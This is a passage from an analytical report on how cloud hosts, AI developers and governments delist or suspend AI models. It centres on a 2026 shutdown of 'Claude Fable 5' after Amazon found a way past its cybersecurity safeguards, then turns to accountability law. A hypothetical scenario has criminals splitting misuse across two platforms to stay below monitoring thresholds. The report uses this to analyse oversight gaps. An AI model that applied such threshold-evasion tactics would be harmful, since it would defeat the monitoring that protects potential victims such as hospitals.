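If the smaller group has the same mix of customers, each alarm is no more likely to be correct than before. But with only ten alarms, the host can spend days on each one, visiting the customer's office, phoning references and asking why the customer needs the model.

The last row shows what could happen if malicious customers try especially hard to join the programme, which they might do because a model with fewer safeguards is more useful to them. Almost half of the alarms are now correct, but only because malicious customers make up a much larger share of the group. One malicious customer still gets through and now has access to a stronger model than before. An invitation-only programme may avoid this better than one that accepts applications, because attackers can't easily volunteer.

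Most of the protection in the second row comes from excluding people, whether or not the check works. The host turns away 99,000 customers, about 20 of them malicious, so it excludes roughly 5,000 legitimate customers for every malicious one, compared with 56 when it screened everyone and suspended those it flagged. The harm per customer may be small, since most don't need the restricted model and can use others. But some do need it. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have as much reason to look for security flaws as a Glasswing partner, but fewer contacts at Anthropic.

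A malicious customer with a 10% chance of slipping past one host's check has a 27% chance of getting past at least one if it applies to three hosts whose checks make unrelated mistakes. About five of the 20 malicious customers would then get through instead of two. Hosts could prevent this by sharing their lists of rejected customers, but then the roughly 1,000 customers flagged by mistake could lose access to every host.

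## Delisting and suspension by hosts, developers and governments

When vetting fails to keep out the wrong customers, or when the problem is the model itself, a host, developer or government has to block access. Their options range from declining to sell a new model to switching off one that people already rely on.

### Five ways to withhold a model

The mildest measure is for a host to refuse to list a model or to delay listing it. This breaks no products, because no customer has yet built anything on the model there. Microsoft normally offers OpenAI's new models on the day they come out, but in August 2025 it kept Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in a restricted preview. The Grok chatbot had posted a series of pro-Hitler messages days before the model's launch, and Dataconomy (2025) reports that this caused considerable concern inside Microsoft.

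A host can also close a model to new customers, as AWS and Microsoft routinely do with ageing models. When Microsoft marks a Foundry model as deprecated, any Azure subscription that has already deployed that version can keep using it, but a new subscription can't, even if it belongs to the same company. AWS has a similar rule for models that it launched on Bedrock before September 2026, and warns existing customers that they may lose an old model if they stop using it. Closing a dangerous model to new customers is a weak response, because a fraud ring that already uses the model keeps its access.

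Suspending an account is much harsher on the customer, who loses the service at once, as does everyone who uses the customer's product. A host, or a developer that runs the model itself, can suspend an account within minutes. Governments sometimes ask for suspensions. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 US officials asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company from Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly.

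Suspending a model affects every customer who uses it, but they keep their accounts and can use other models. For a single vendor, this may be less of a problem than losing its Bedrock account, which would force it to find a new supplier. A vendor that loses only Fable 5 can switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening, if its software allows that.

Delisting permanently removes a model from the catalogue. How much this disrupts customers depends on how much notice they get. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, customers get six months' notice for most models and 45 days' for the rest before AWS withdraws a model that it launched on or after 7 September 2026. A vendor with six months' notice of a delisting could easily suffer less than one facing a suspension without warning. However, these schedules are for models that newer ones have superseded. A host that had found a serious danger would presumably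 rely on its contracts to act sooner.

The table ranks the acts by how many customers they affect and how hard they are to reverse.

| Act | Who can do it | How fast | Effect on running products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or delaying a listing | The host; the developer, by not supplying the model | At once | None |
| Closing a model to new customers | The host, sometimes after the developer's decision | Usually on an announced date | They keep running |
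| Suspending an account | The company that runs the model or checks the credentials | Minutes | One customer's products stop, including for its clients |
| Suspending a model | The company that runs it, with or without a government order | Hours, in the Fable 5 case | Every product that calls the model stops or switches to another |
| Delisting a model | The host on its own platform; the developer on every route | Routinely 45 days to six months; perhaps at once in an emergency | Customers have to move to another model or another route |

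A government can cause any of these by ordering the host or the developer to act. Amazon's experience in 2010 suggests that it can also do so without an order.

### WikiLeaks and Parler

Amazon removed customers from its cloud long before it sold AI models there. At the end of November 2010 WikiLeaks, which had just begun publishing leaked US diplomatic cables, moved its site to Amazon's servers because attackers kept knocking it offline. Staff of Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked Amazon about it. Amazon stopped hosting the site on 1 December.

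Lieberman had no power to order this. Amazon denied that it had acted because of the government's enquiry. It said that WikiLeaks had broken its terms by publishing material that WikiLeaks had no rights to and that could endanger people. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because the enquiry and the breach of terms came at the same time. WikiLeaks was back online within about a day, on servers in Sweden.

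After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, AWS told Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, that over several weeks it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler was not dealing with such posts effectively. AWS suspended Parler late on 10 January, with about a day's notice. Parler sued, but a federal judge in Seattle declined to order AWS to restore its service. Parler returned in mid-February with a smaller host.

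Amazon's refusal disrupted WikiLeaks for about a day and Parler for about five weeks. Parler had far more software and data to move, and Apple and Google removed its app from their stores in the same few days. This fits the earlier delisting calculation, in which a refusal does much more damage when other companies also refuse.

In both cases, AWS needed only its contract to act within days. But these were account suspensions, and Amazon lost one customer each time, so they don't show that it would remove a popular AI model as quickly.

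### Grok after the image scandal

Early in 2026, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent, which gave a host an obvious opportunity to remove the model. xAI responded by limiting the image feature to paying users. One expert told Fortune (2026) that this was a blunt instrument that would not stop the abuse.

Those who wanted stronger action mostly appealed to app stores and xAI rather than to cloud platforms. Three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores, and a coalition made the same demand in UltraViolet's *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations*. The Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026) announced a letter to xAI from Dana Nessel and 35 other attorneys general.

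Microsoft, which already sold Grok models in Foundry, expanded its range. On 19 February it added Grok 4.1 Fast to Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI assistants. PUPUWEB's *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast now available in Copilot Studio for US customers*, a repost of Microsoft's notice to administrators, describes the model as text-only and off by default. xAI hosts the model for Copilot Studio under xAI's own terms. Eight days later Microsoft made Grok 4.0 generally available in Foundry and added Grok 4.1 Fast to Foundry as well. Grok 4.20 followed in April, according to Moneypenny's *Grok 4.20 is now available in Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

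When Microsoft launched Grok 4.1 Fast on Foundry in February 2026, it told customers that its own tests had found higher risks in the model than in others on Azure, including a higher risk of explicit content (Moneypenny, 2026, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*). Microsoft therefore added a safety prompt that customers can't disable, and advised them to filter the outputs and run their own tests.

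Part of the explanation may be that Microsoft was not selling the image generator that had caused the scandal. None of the ten Grok models on its retirement schedule of June 2026 appears from its name to generate images. Microsoft may reasonably have thought that a text model for programmers and analysts posed a different problem. Still, its tests gave it a safety reason to hold back the new model, and it chose to sell the model with conditions attached. Conditional sale is a sixth option, missing from the ranking above, and probably the one hosts find most attractive because they keep the sales.

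Microsoft retired four Grok models on 1 May 2026. Its retirement schedule lists a newer Grok model as the replacement for each, which suggests ordinary turnover. By the end of August, Microsoft's *grok-4.6* page listed xAI's newer model in preview, and Microsoft was selling it directly.

No host appears to have delisted a frontier model on safety grounds, but a quiet removal would be hard to spot. Hosts routinely retire models, and Microsoft's retirement schedule lists dates and replacements but no reasons. The closest case is the delay of Grok 4 in 2025, which ended within weeks. Microsoft listed the model that September. Nasir reported for Tom's Hardware that the listing came with a warning that Grok 4 was not a model to "deploy and forget".

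### Claude Fable 5: from release to shutdown

The most important suspension so far is that of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 together with the less restricted Mythos 5. AWS offered Fable 5 both on Bedrock and through the Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026).

A source close to Anthropic told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, that the company had notified officials of the release several times and that they had not objected. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it for launch days earlier, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times for a report that The Irish Times published as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. The executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed on 2 June gave the government no mechanism for stopping a release.

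Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past some of its cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, according to two sources familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the government's response to the Mythos models because hackers might use them against banks. Jassy told Bessent the same day, and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models.

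On Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source at Anthropic said this call took place at 1pm Eastern Time. Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and that other companies' models could produce the same results, but did not persuade officials.

The formal order arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed government approval before letting any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees.

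By about 10pm Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone, less than five hours after it received the order and less than four days after the release.

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government had used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Lutnick relied on powers that lawmakers never designed for AI systems people use over the internet. Anthropic complied, and no court ruled on the order's legality before the controls ended.

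### Three accounts of the same two days

The administration presents the order as a last resort. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said officials imposed the controls reluctantly and hoped to lift them soon.

Anthropic says that the government overreacted to a minor finding and never explained it properly. In its statement that Friday, it acknowledged seeing a demonstration but said the flaws the model had found were few, simple and already known. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

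Amazon has said almost nothing publicly about what happened. Its spokesperson told several outlets that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that the company doesn't share the details. According to Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*, Amazon did not confirm that it had talked to officials about Anthropic's models.

These accounts and the press reports conflict on several points, starting with who approached whom. In Herrera and Nolan's version, Jassy raised the matter himself. But Politico, as Nolan relates, quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the new model. Both could be true if an official asked Amazon to look at Fable 5 and Jassy then brought up the results on an unrelated call. Both versions come from people familiar with Amazon's side, who may prefer to say that the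 company answered a question or mentioned something in passing rather than that it reported its own partner.

The Financial Times reported that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday, while Axios and Fortune reported that he or his company did so on Thursday. Thursday has more support, though he may have spoken to them on both days. The day matters because a first conversation on Friday afternoon would have come after the government's ultimatum and couldn't have caused it.

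Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, and Reuters's source described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. Neither outlet names the others, so it isn't clear whether any of them was another host.

The accounts differ most on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side says that it got a call at 1pm with a 90-minute deadline, that it had no earlier hint of a national security threat, and that it was given no details of the threat. Possibly the morning's talks took place, but officials did not describe the problem as a national security threat until the afternoon. It seems fairly well established that Amodei declined to withdraw the model voluntarily, since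 Politico's reporting agrees with Sacks on this, but it is unclear how much he knew about the government's reasons when he declined.

Semafor also reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic told it that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. The haste is easier to understand if the suspicion was sound, but the administration lifted the controls without publishing any evidence for it.

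### Back online, in stages

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but their talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) puts their number at roughly 100, and Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) adds that they included federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

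Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained the new classifier for Fable 5 to block the reported method. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, quick notice of serious bypasses, and a share of its computing power for government research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for how severe a bypass is.

The new classifier may have removed very little danger. Anthropic checked the reported method's results against other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in this result. It had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She reached a similar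 view and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. The administration argues that Mythos-class models are more dangerous than all others, so a hole in their safeguards matters more. This is a reasonable worry about the underlying model, but it would be more convincing if the reported bypass had let the model do something that weaker models couldn't.

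Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Anthropic promised customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry only that it would restore their access as quickly as possible, and they regained it soon afterwards. Companies that had chosen a cloud host for reliability were therefore without the model for longer than Anthropic's direct customers.

The shutdown would have left the software vendor from the earlier examples with urgent work on a Friday night. If its product called Fable 5 by name, requests would have failed until someone changed the setting. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a company whose software automatically adopts a developer's newest model could have come to depend on Fable 5 without deciding to. The firm also advises companies to check for indirect routes, since a sales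 tool or coding program may pass requests to a suspended model through another platform. Switching to Opus 4.8 would get the vendor's product running again, but the vendor might have promised the insurer to test any new model before using it on claims.

Fable 5 had been on sale for less than four days, so few companies can have built much on it. The same order against a model that had been available for a year would do far more harm.

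### Whether the hosts' power mattered

The host gave the warning, the government gave the order and the developer switched the model off. Supporters and critics of the leverage argument can both find some evidence for their views in this case.

Supporters can point out that Amazon, as a host, quickly found a fault in Anthropic's model and got someone to act on it. Its researchers found the problem within about two days of the release, after government agencies and outside testers had spent much longer on the same safeguards. Its chief executive was able to describe it to the Treasury Secretary the same day. An independent researcher with the same finding would probably have emailed Anthropic and waited for a response.

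However, Amazon acted as a whistleblower rather than a bouncer, in Kraakman's terms, and it did not need to be a host to do so. It learned of the bypass by testing the model, and nothing in the reports suggests that it used Bedrock's records of customers' prompts. Any capable security team with an account could have run the same tests. The White House listened to Jassy because he runs one of the world's largest companies. Amazon has also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so its motives were mixed.

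Amazon could have suspended Fable 5 on Bedrock on Thursday while it waited for a fix, but none of the reports mentions a suspension. Amazon's private agreement with Anthropic may not have allowed one. The company may also have seen little point, since anyone who wanted to misuse the model could have opened an account with Anthropic that afternoon.

The government's order had no such limit. It went only to the developer, and this removed the model from direct access and from all three clouds in an evening. For a fault in the model itself, rather than misuse by one customer, the developer was the obvious enforcement point. Going through the hosts would have required three orders instead of one.

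On Bedrock and in the Google-managed service, the host runs the model on servers that Anthropic can't access, so AWS and Google must themselves have carried out the last step in disabling the models or set up a way for Anthropic to trigger it. The published accounts describe Anthropic disabling the models but not what happened on the hosts' machines. The hosts evidently cooperated within hours, but Anthropic was acting on a legal order. Nobody knows whether AWS would have been as quick if Anthropic had made the same request on its own initiative, as in the earlier example of the new classifier.

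The hosts' power would have mattered much more if Anthropic had defied the order. The government could then have ordered AWS and Google to remove the copies on their servers, and Microsoft to stop selling the model. It might also have targeted the rented computers on which Anthropic runs its direct service. This remained hypothetical because Amodei, who had refused a request, obeyed the order. Still, the best argument for regarding hosts as enforcement points against developers is that a government could turn to them when a developer won't comply.

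It is also unclear how much Amazon's warning contributed, because relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls on Anthropic even before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's warning seems to have prompted the order without being its only cause, since the agency was already pressing for action and at least five other companies were on the phone, so the government might have acted that week or soon afterwards anyway.

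The case also bears on the premise that hosts act when, and only when, safety requires it. Amazon appears to have been right that the bypass existed. But the danger was small if Anthropic's tests are sound, and the response made the model unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, criticised the choice of export controls because they also stopped allies from using the model for cyber defence. Amazon didn't write the order and can't be blamed for its form, and Jassy had reportedly raised concerns about the whole industry. But a host that reports a problem to a government can't control the response. In future, a cautious host might therefore keep a minor finding to itself, and a less scrupulous one might use a report to get a competitor's model off the market.

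### The Pentagon's designation

Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration had put more direct pressure on the hosts by acting against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for controlling autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. When they couldn't agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to a US business before. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

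According to Herrera and Nolan, the designation barred the US military from using Claude, and defence contractors from using it in work on Pentagon contracts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so dropping Claude altogether would have been an easy way to please a valuable customer.

None of the three clouds delisted Claude after the designation. On 9 June, months later, Microsoft's schedule listed eight Claude models in Foundry, with retirement dates from October 2026 to April 2027. AWS began selling Fable 5 that month through both of its routes. Google must have offered it too, since Google Cloud was among the platforms on which Anthropic promised to restore it. Anthropic's sales through the three clouds also grew quickly in the first half of the year, so the designation cannot have deterred many of the hosts' other customers.

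The designation covered only Pentagon work, so the hosts' legal duty did not conflict with their commercial interest. A broader order forbidding military suppliers to do any business with Anthropic would have made each host choose between the Pentagon and Claude. If all three had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost the platforms that bring in about half its revenue, and possibly much of its computing capacity, without any finding that its models were unsafe. The dispute began because Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions on how the military used its models. Anyone who can put pressure on the hosts can use their leverage over developers, and may want fewer safeguards.

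Even the narrow designation is hard to apply on a cloud platform. A host can easily recognise the Pentagon's own accounts, but a contractor may use one account for both a missile project and its staff canteen, and the host would have to know which requests belong to which. In practice, compliance therefore depends mostly on the contractor. The Pentagon itself also seems not to have fully followed the ban. In June, the Irish Times reported statements by US officials and company executives that it was still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

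## Whether shared responsibility leaves anyone answerable

During the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic had to explain itself to the government for more than two weeks before its model could return. Amazon, whose warning seems to have prompted the shutdown, said almost nothing publicly about its role, and no one made it say more. Whether this is a problem depends on what accountability requires.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability narrowly enough to test for it. An actor is accountable when it has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The consequences can be a fine or just bad publicity, and they don't have to come from the forum. An ombudsman, for example, may expose bad practice and leave parliament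 to act on it.

Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but his test also works for companies. Anthropic met it in the case of Fable 5, because it had to satisfy officials who could keep the model off the market. Amazon apparently did not, since no forum is known to have required its executives to answer questions. Microsoft's two reviews of the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure differ in a similar way. The first was mostly an announcement that Microsoft had found no breach. By the second, Microsoft was responding to detailed allegations from journalists who could publish a reply. Bovens would probably count that as informal accountability.

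He also separates accountability from control, which includes directing someone's conduct in advance. The leverage argument is about control. A host may have a great deal of control over its customers without having to explain to anyone how it uses that control, or why it doesn't.

### Many hands

Accountability becomes difficult when many people contribute to an outcome and outsiders can't tell who did what. The political theorist Dennis Thompson discussed this "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. Within one organisation, a court can fine the whole organisation without working out which employee made the mistake, a crude solution that Bovens calls corporate accountability. That is much harder when the people work for several companies, because there is no larger organisation to fine.

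Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996 and returned to it with co-authors in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). Her account of blame, which she took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, holds that a party is to blame for a harm if it helped cause the harm and was at fault in doing so. When many parties contribute to a harm, its causes are hard to trace.

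Programmers have long treated bugs as inevitable, which also makes fault hard to establish. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because even a good model makes some errors. If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts to use a known bypass, its developer can describe any miss as part of the expected 1%. Nissenbaum also complained of "ownership without liability", meaning that software companies kept the rights to their products while disclaiming responsibility for them in their terms of service.

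In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh extended the problem to AI sold as a cloud service. A traditional software company controlled its finished product, even if it contained other companies' components. In a cloud service, each company keeps control of its own part while the product is running. The vendor that sells claims software to an insurer can't inspect Claude or keep it running, and depends on AWS for the service and any changes to it.

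Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows who it deals with directly, and perhaps who those parties deal with, but little beyond that. AWS knows the vendor, may know of the insurer, and probably doesn't know the claims handler exists. Cobbe and colleagues therefore doubt that risk assessments can work well in these supply chains, because an assessment requires knowing both how a company built the model and how people use it, and often no company knows enough about both.

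They conclude that finding the right company to hold responsible takes more work, not that holding one company responsible is always wrong. A Jotwell review of their article mentions strict liability as a possible way around the difficulty, since it makes a company pay for a harm even if nobody proves the company was at fault.

### The diffusion argument

The diffusion argument is the claim that dividing functions between developer and host leaves no one answerable for safety failures. It has four premises:

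1. The developer knows the model but may not see how customers use it on a host's platform.
2. The host may see the use but did not build the model.
3. When something goes wrong, each can point to the other.
4. Outsiders cannot tell which of them failed.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "accountability fragmentation" for much the same problem. It gives several reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the user at the end of a supply chain. A company may keep the knowledge confidential, or may not realise it has created a risk. The risk may also come from how several companies' products interact, so that no company could have found it by examining only its own product.

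### Six weeks on two platforms

Suppose a criminal group sets up two companies. One opens an AWS account and uses Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock to look for flaws in the software hospitals use to store patient records. The other uses the same model in Microsoft Foundry to write code that exploits those flaws. After six weeks the group attacks, and forty hospitals lose access to their records.

Suppose also that AWS and Anthropic each investigate any account that makes 20 suspicious requests in a month. The group makes 15 a month from each of its two accounts, so neither company investigates. If all 30 had come from one account, they would have led to an investigation.

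The premise about the developer holds on Bedrock, where Anthropic can't see the group's prompts, but not in Foundry, where Anthropic runs the model and reviews flagged text itself. Anthropic could therefore have seen the half of the suspicious requests sent through Foundry. To find the other half, it would have needed to ask AWS about a company with a different name and no obvious connection to the first.

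The second premise depends on having a host that can monitor requests, which isn't always the case. AWS could see the requests on Bedrock, but Microsoft couldn't see those on Foundry, where it only sells Claude and bills customers.

Not having built the model also puts AWS at only a limited disadvantage. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass, and recognising a request for help breaking into a hospital's computers doesn't require knowing how Anthropic trained Claude. The disadvantage would be greater if AWS had to decide whether Claude should have refused the request, because AWS might not know what Anthropic's tests had found.

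AWS could argue that Claude should have refused. Anthropic could reply that AWS had the prompts from Bedrock and did nothing. Microsoft could cite its terms, which disclaim responsibility for other companies' products. All three could blame the criminals, who lied about their business and broke every contract they had signed.

All of these answers could be correct. AWS and Anthropic both contributed to the harm in some sense but may not have been at fault by their own rules, since each account stayed below the threshold for an investigation. The attack succeeded partly because it was no one's job to compare the two accounts.

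The companies could still be held responsible even if each blamed the other. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By that standard, Anthropic would answer for Claude's failure to refuse on both platforms and for monitoring in Foundry, while AWS would answer for monitoring on Bedrock. A forum could reach this result by asking detailed enough questions. It would have more trouble assigning responsibility for the missing comparison, because neither company had agreed to make it and neither could have made it alone.

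The hospitals know about the attack but probably don't know that Claude was involved. If the police seize the group's computers and discover this, they still need records from AWS and Anthropic to work out what each company missed.

A court could order the companies to produce those records, but only if they still exist. AWS keeps Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days. If investigators contact AWS a week after the attack, on day 49, they may find nothing from before day 19. If the group had used Opus 4.8, AWS would have kept no prompts.

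Cooper and colleagues think it is difficult but technically possible to trace a harm through components from different suppliers. The paired reference numbers on the Claude Platform on AWS already help a little. The fourth premise is therefore largely true of hospitals, journalists and researchers, but less true of a court that acts quickly. Researchers are at a particular disadvantage because the relationships between organisations in these supply chains are relatively poorly documented, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

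### Who has to report

A law can reduce the confusion by naming a company that must report serious incidents. The table shows how the laws of California and New York apply to the scenario, and the text below it explains those laws.

| Party | What it could notice | Who it must tell about misuse of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Suspicious requests on Bedrock | No one under these laws |
| Microsoft | Who pays for the Foundry account and how much they spend | No one under these laws |
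| Anthropic | Suspicious requests in Foundry; unusual usage on Bedrock if AWS mentions it | A state office in California and, from 2027, one in New York, but only for the gravest incidents |
| The hospitals | The attack, but probably not Claude's part in it | No one under these laws, though they may report voluntarily |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

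The law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer has to report only incidents involving "its frontier models", so AWS has no duty to report the misuse of Claude on Bedrock. Amazon might count as a frontier developer because of the models it trains itself, but it would then have to report only incidents involving those models. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, considers the law unusual because it focuses on developers rather than the businesses that use their tools.

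SB 53 is less clear about transparency reports. A frontier developer must publish one when it deploys a new frontier model, and the law defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, which is what a host does. The text doesn't specify that the developer must have trained the model itself. If Google counts as a frontier developer, a regulator could perhaps argue that it must publish a report on Claude. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this, and a similar argument would be hard to make about incidents, where the wording is narrower.

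SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so if AWS knows about it and Anthropic doesn't, the period hasn't started. Cobbe and colleagues criticised a draft of the EU AI Act because it could have made companies that merely used a model responsible for how someone else had trained it. SB 53 has a milder problem in the opposite direction, because it gives the reporting duty to the developer, which may not have the facts when a host runs the model.

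If thieves stole the copy of Claude on AWS's servers and someone was injured as a result, for example, Anthropic would have to report a theft that perhaps only AWS had noticed. The private contract between them presumably requires AWS to tell Anthropic, but SB 53 doesn't.

The hospital attack probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident anyway. Harm from misuse has to be catastrophic, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. If the incident is a cyberattack, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. Here the criminals directed the work, so Anthropic would probably have nothing to report even if the damage passed $1 billion. For biological and chemical weapons, the model only needs to have given expert-level help, provided the harm is large enough. For most misuse, then, neither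 the host nor the developer has to report anything, so it matters little which of them has the reporting duty.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final amendments in March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. That would include a copy of Claude on a host's server there, but the Act again defines a frontier developer as whoever trained the model. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which predates the final amendments, confirms that the Act doesn't regulate deployers as a separate class.

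Hochul's memo on the amendments, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. That is much shorter than California's 15 days, but a developer that investigates for a month before concluding that an incident occurred could still report later in New York than in California. Whether a host has to report under Illinois's SB 315 would also depend on which companies the duty covers and whether it extends to models that a company only hosts.

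Under Bovens's test, these laws do make large developers accountable for reporting incidents. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't. In New York, the attorney general and an office within the Department of Financial Services can act against large developers, according to Davis Polk. The hospitals couldn't sue under the RAISE Act because, as IRMI explains, it gives private parties no right to do so.

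The public will learn fairly little from the California reports. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year from 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents, and an AWS employee could presumably use the same channel. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the others.

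The EU has a comparable gap, according to Kontosis, whom Ansari cites. The AI Act gives duties to the developers of general-purpose models but largely leaves open who answers for harm once those models are in use. Lawmakers did not have to leave this open, since they have given cloud companies reporting duties before. Heim and colleagues note that compute providers already have to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

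### Who took the blame in real cases

The theft of customer credentials for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service is a useful comparison because it involved OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft cut off the thieves and sued them, so sharing the work with OpenAI evidently didn't stop it from acting.

However, Microsoft was the plaintiff, so the lawsuit was about the thieves' conduct. The court had no particular reason to ask how long the misuse had lasted before Microsoft noticed, or whether OpenAI's models should have refused the requests. The case is good evidence that a host will act when criminals harm its customers, but it offers little evidence about whether anyone would hold the host to account if it failed to act.

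Officials have tended to go to the developer. The state attorneys general who objected to Grok's images wrote to xAI, and the US government sent its order about Fable 5 to Anthropic. This made sense in both cases because their concern was the developer's own service or the model itself. Neither case shows how officials would divide the blame for weeks of misuse on a host's servers. The prediction that host and developer would blame each other is plausible, given the terms they have written, but these cases don't confirm it.

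### Divided and duplicated responsibility

Critics of the diffusion argument can reply that two companies may be safer than one. That depends on how the companies share the work. When two lifeguards both watch a whole swimming pool, they duplicate responsibility, and one can notice what the other misses. They lose that protection if they divide responsibility by each watching half the pool, because a swimmer in trouble then depends on one lifeguard.

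Suppose Claude refuses 80% of dangerous requests and a classifier catches 80% of them. If every dangerous request has to get past both and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% get through (20% of 20%), compared with 20% if each request faces only one of them.

Duplication could make both companies less careful, since each may expect the other to catch what it misses. But each filter's success rate would have to fall from 80% to about 55% before the two together did no better than one filter at 80%.

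As with checks on customers, the bigger weakness is assuming that the safeguards make unrelated mistakes. If a company trains its classifier on the same examples Anthropic used to teach Claude to refuse, a disguised request that fools one will often fool the other.

In the hospital scenario, the checks on each request partly overlap, since every prompt has to get past Claude's training and the company running the service can also use classifiers. But AWS monitors one account and Anthropic monitors the other, so the group could stay below the threshold on both platforms even if each company did its job well.

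In Foundry, Microsoft and Anthropic can each suspend a customer's account. But their contracts mostly permit suspension without requiring it, so each company can leave the decision to the other. This is less reassuring than if both were required to act.

Contracts can also assign duties clearly. AWS and Anthropic could agree that AWS will investigate flagged traffic within a day and tell Anthropic about serious cases. They must have agreed on something similar for Fable 5, since AWS staff carry out the human review that Anthropic requires. This makes AWS answerable to Anthropic to some extent, because Anthropic can ask how the review is going and could withhold its next model if the answer is poor.

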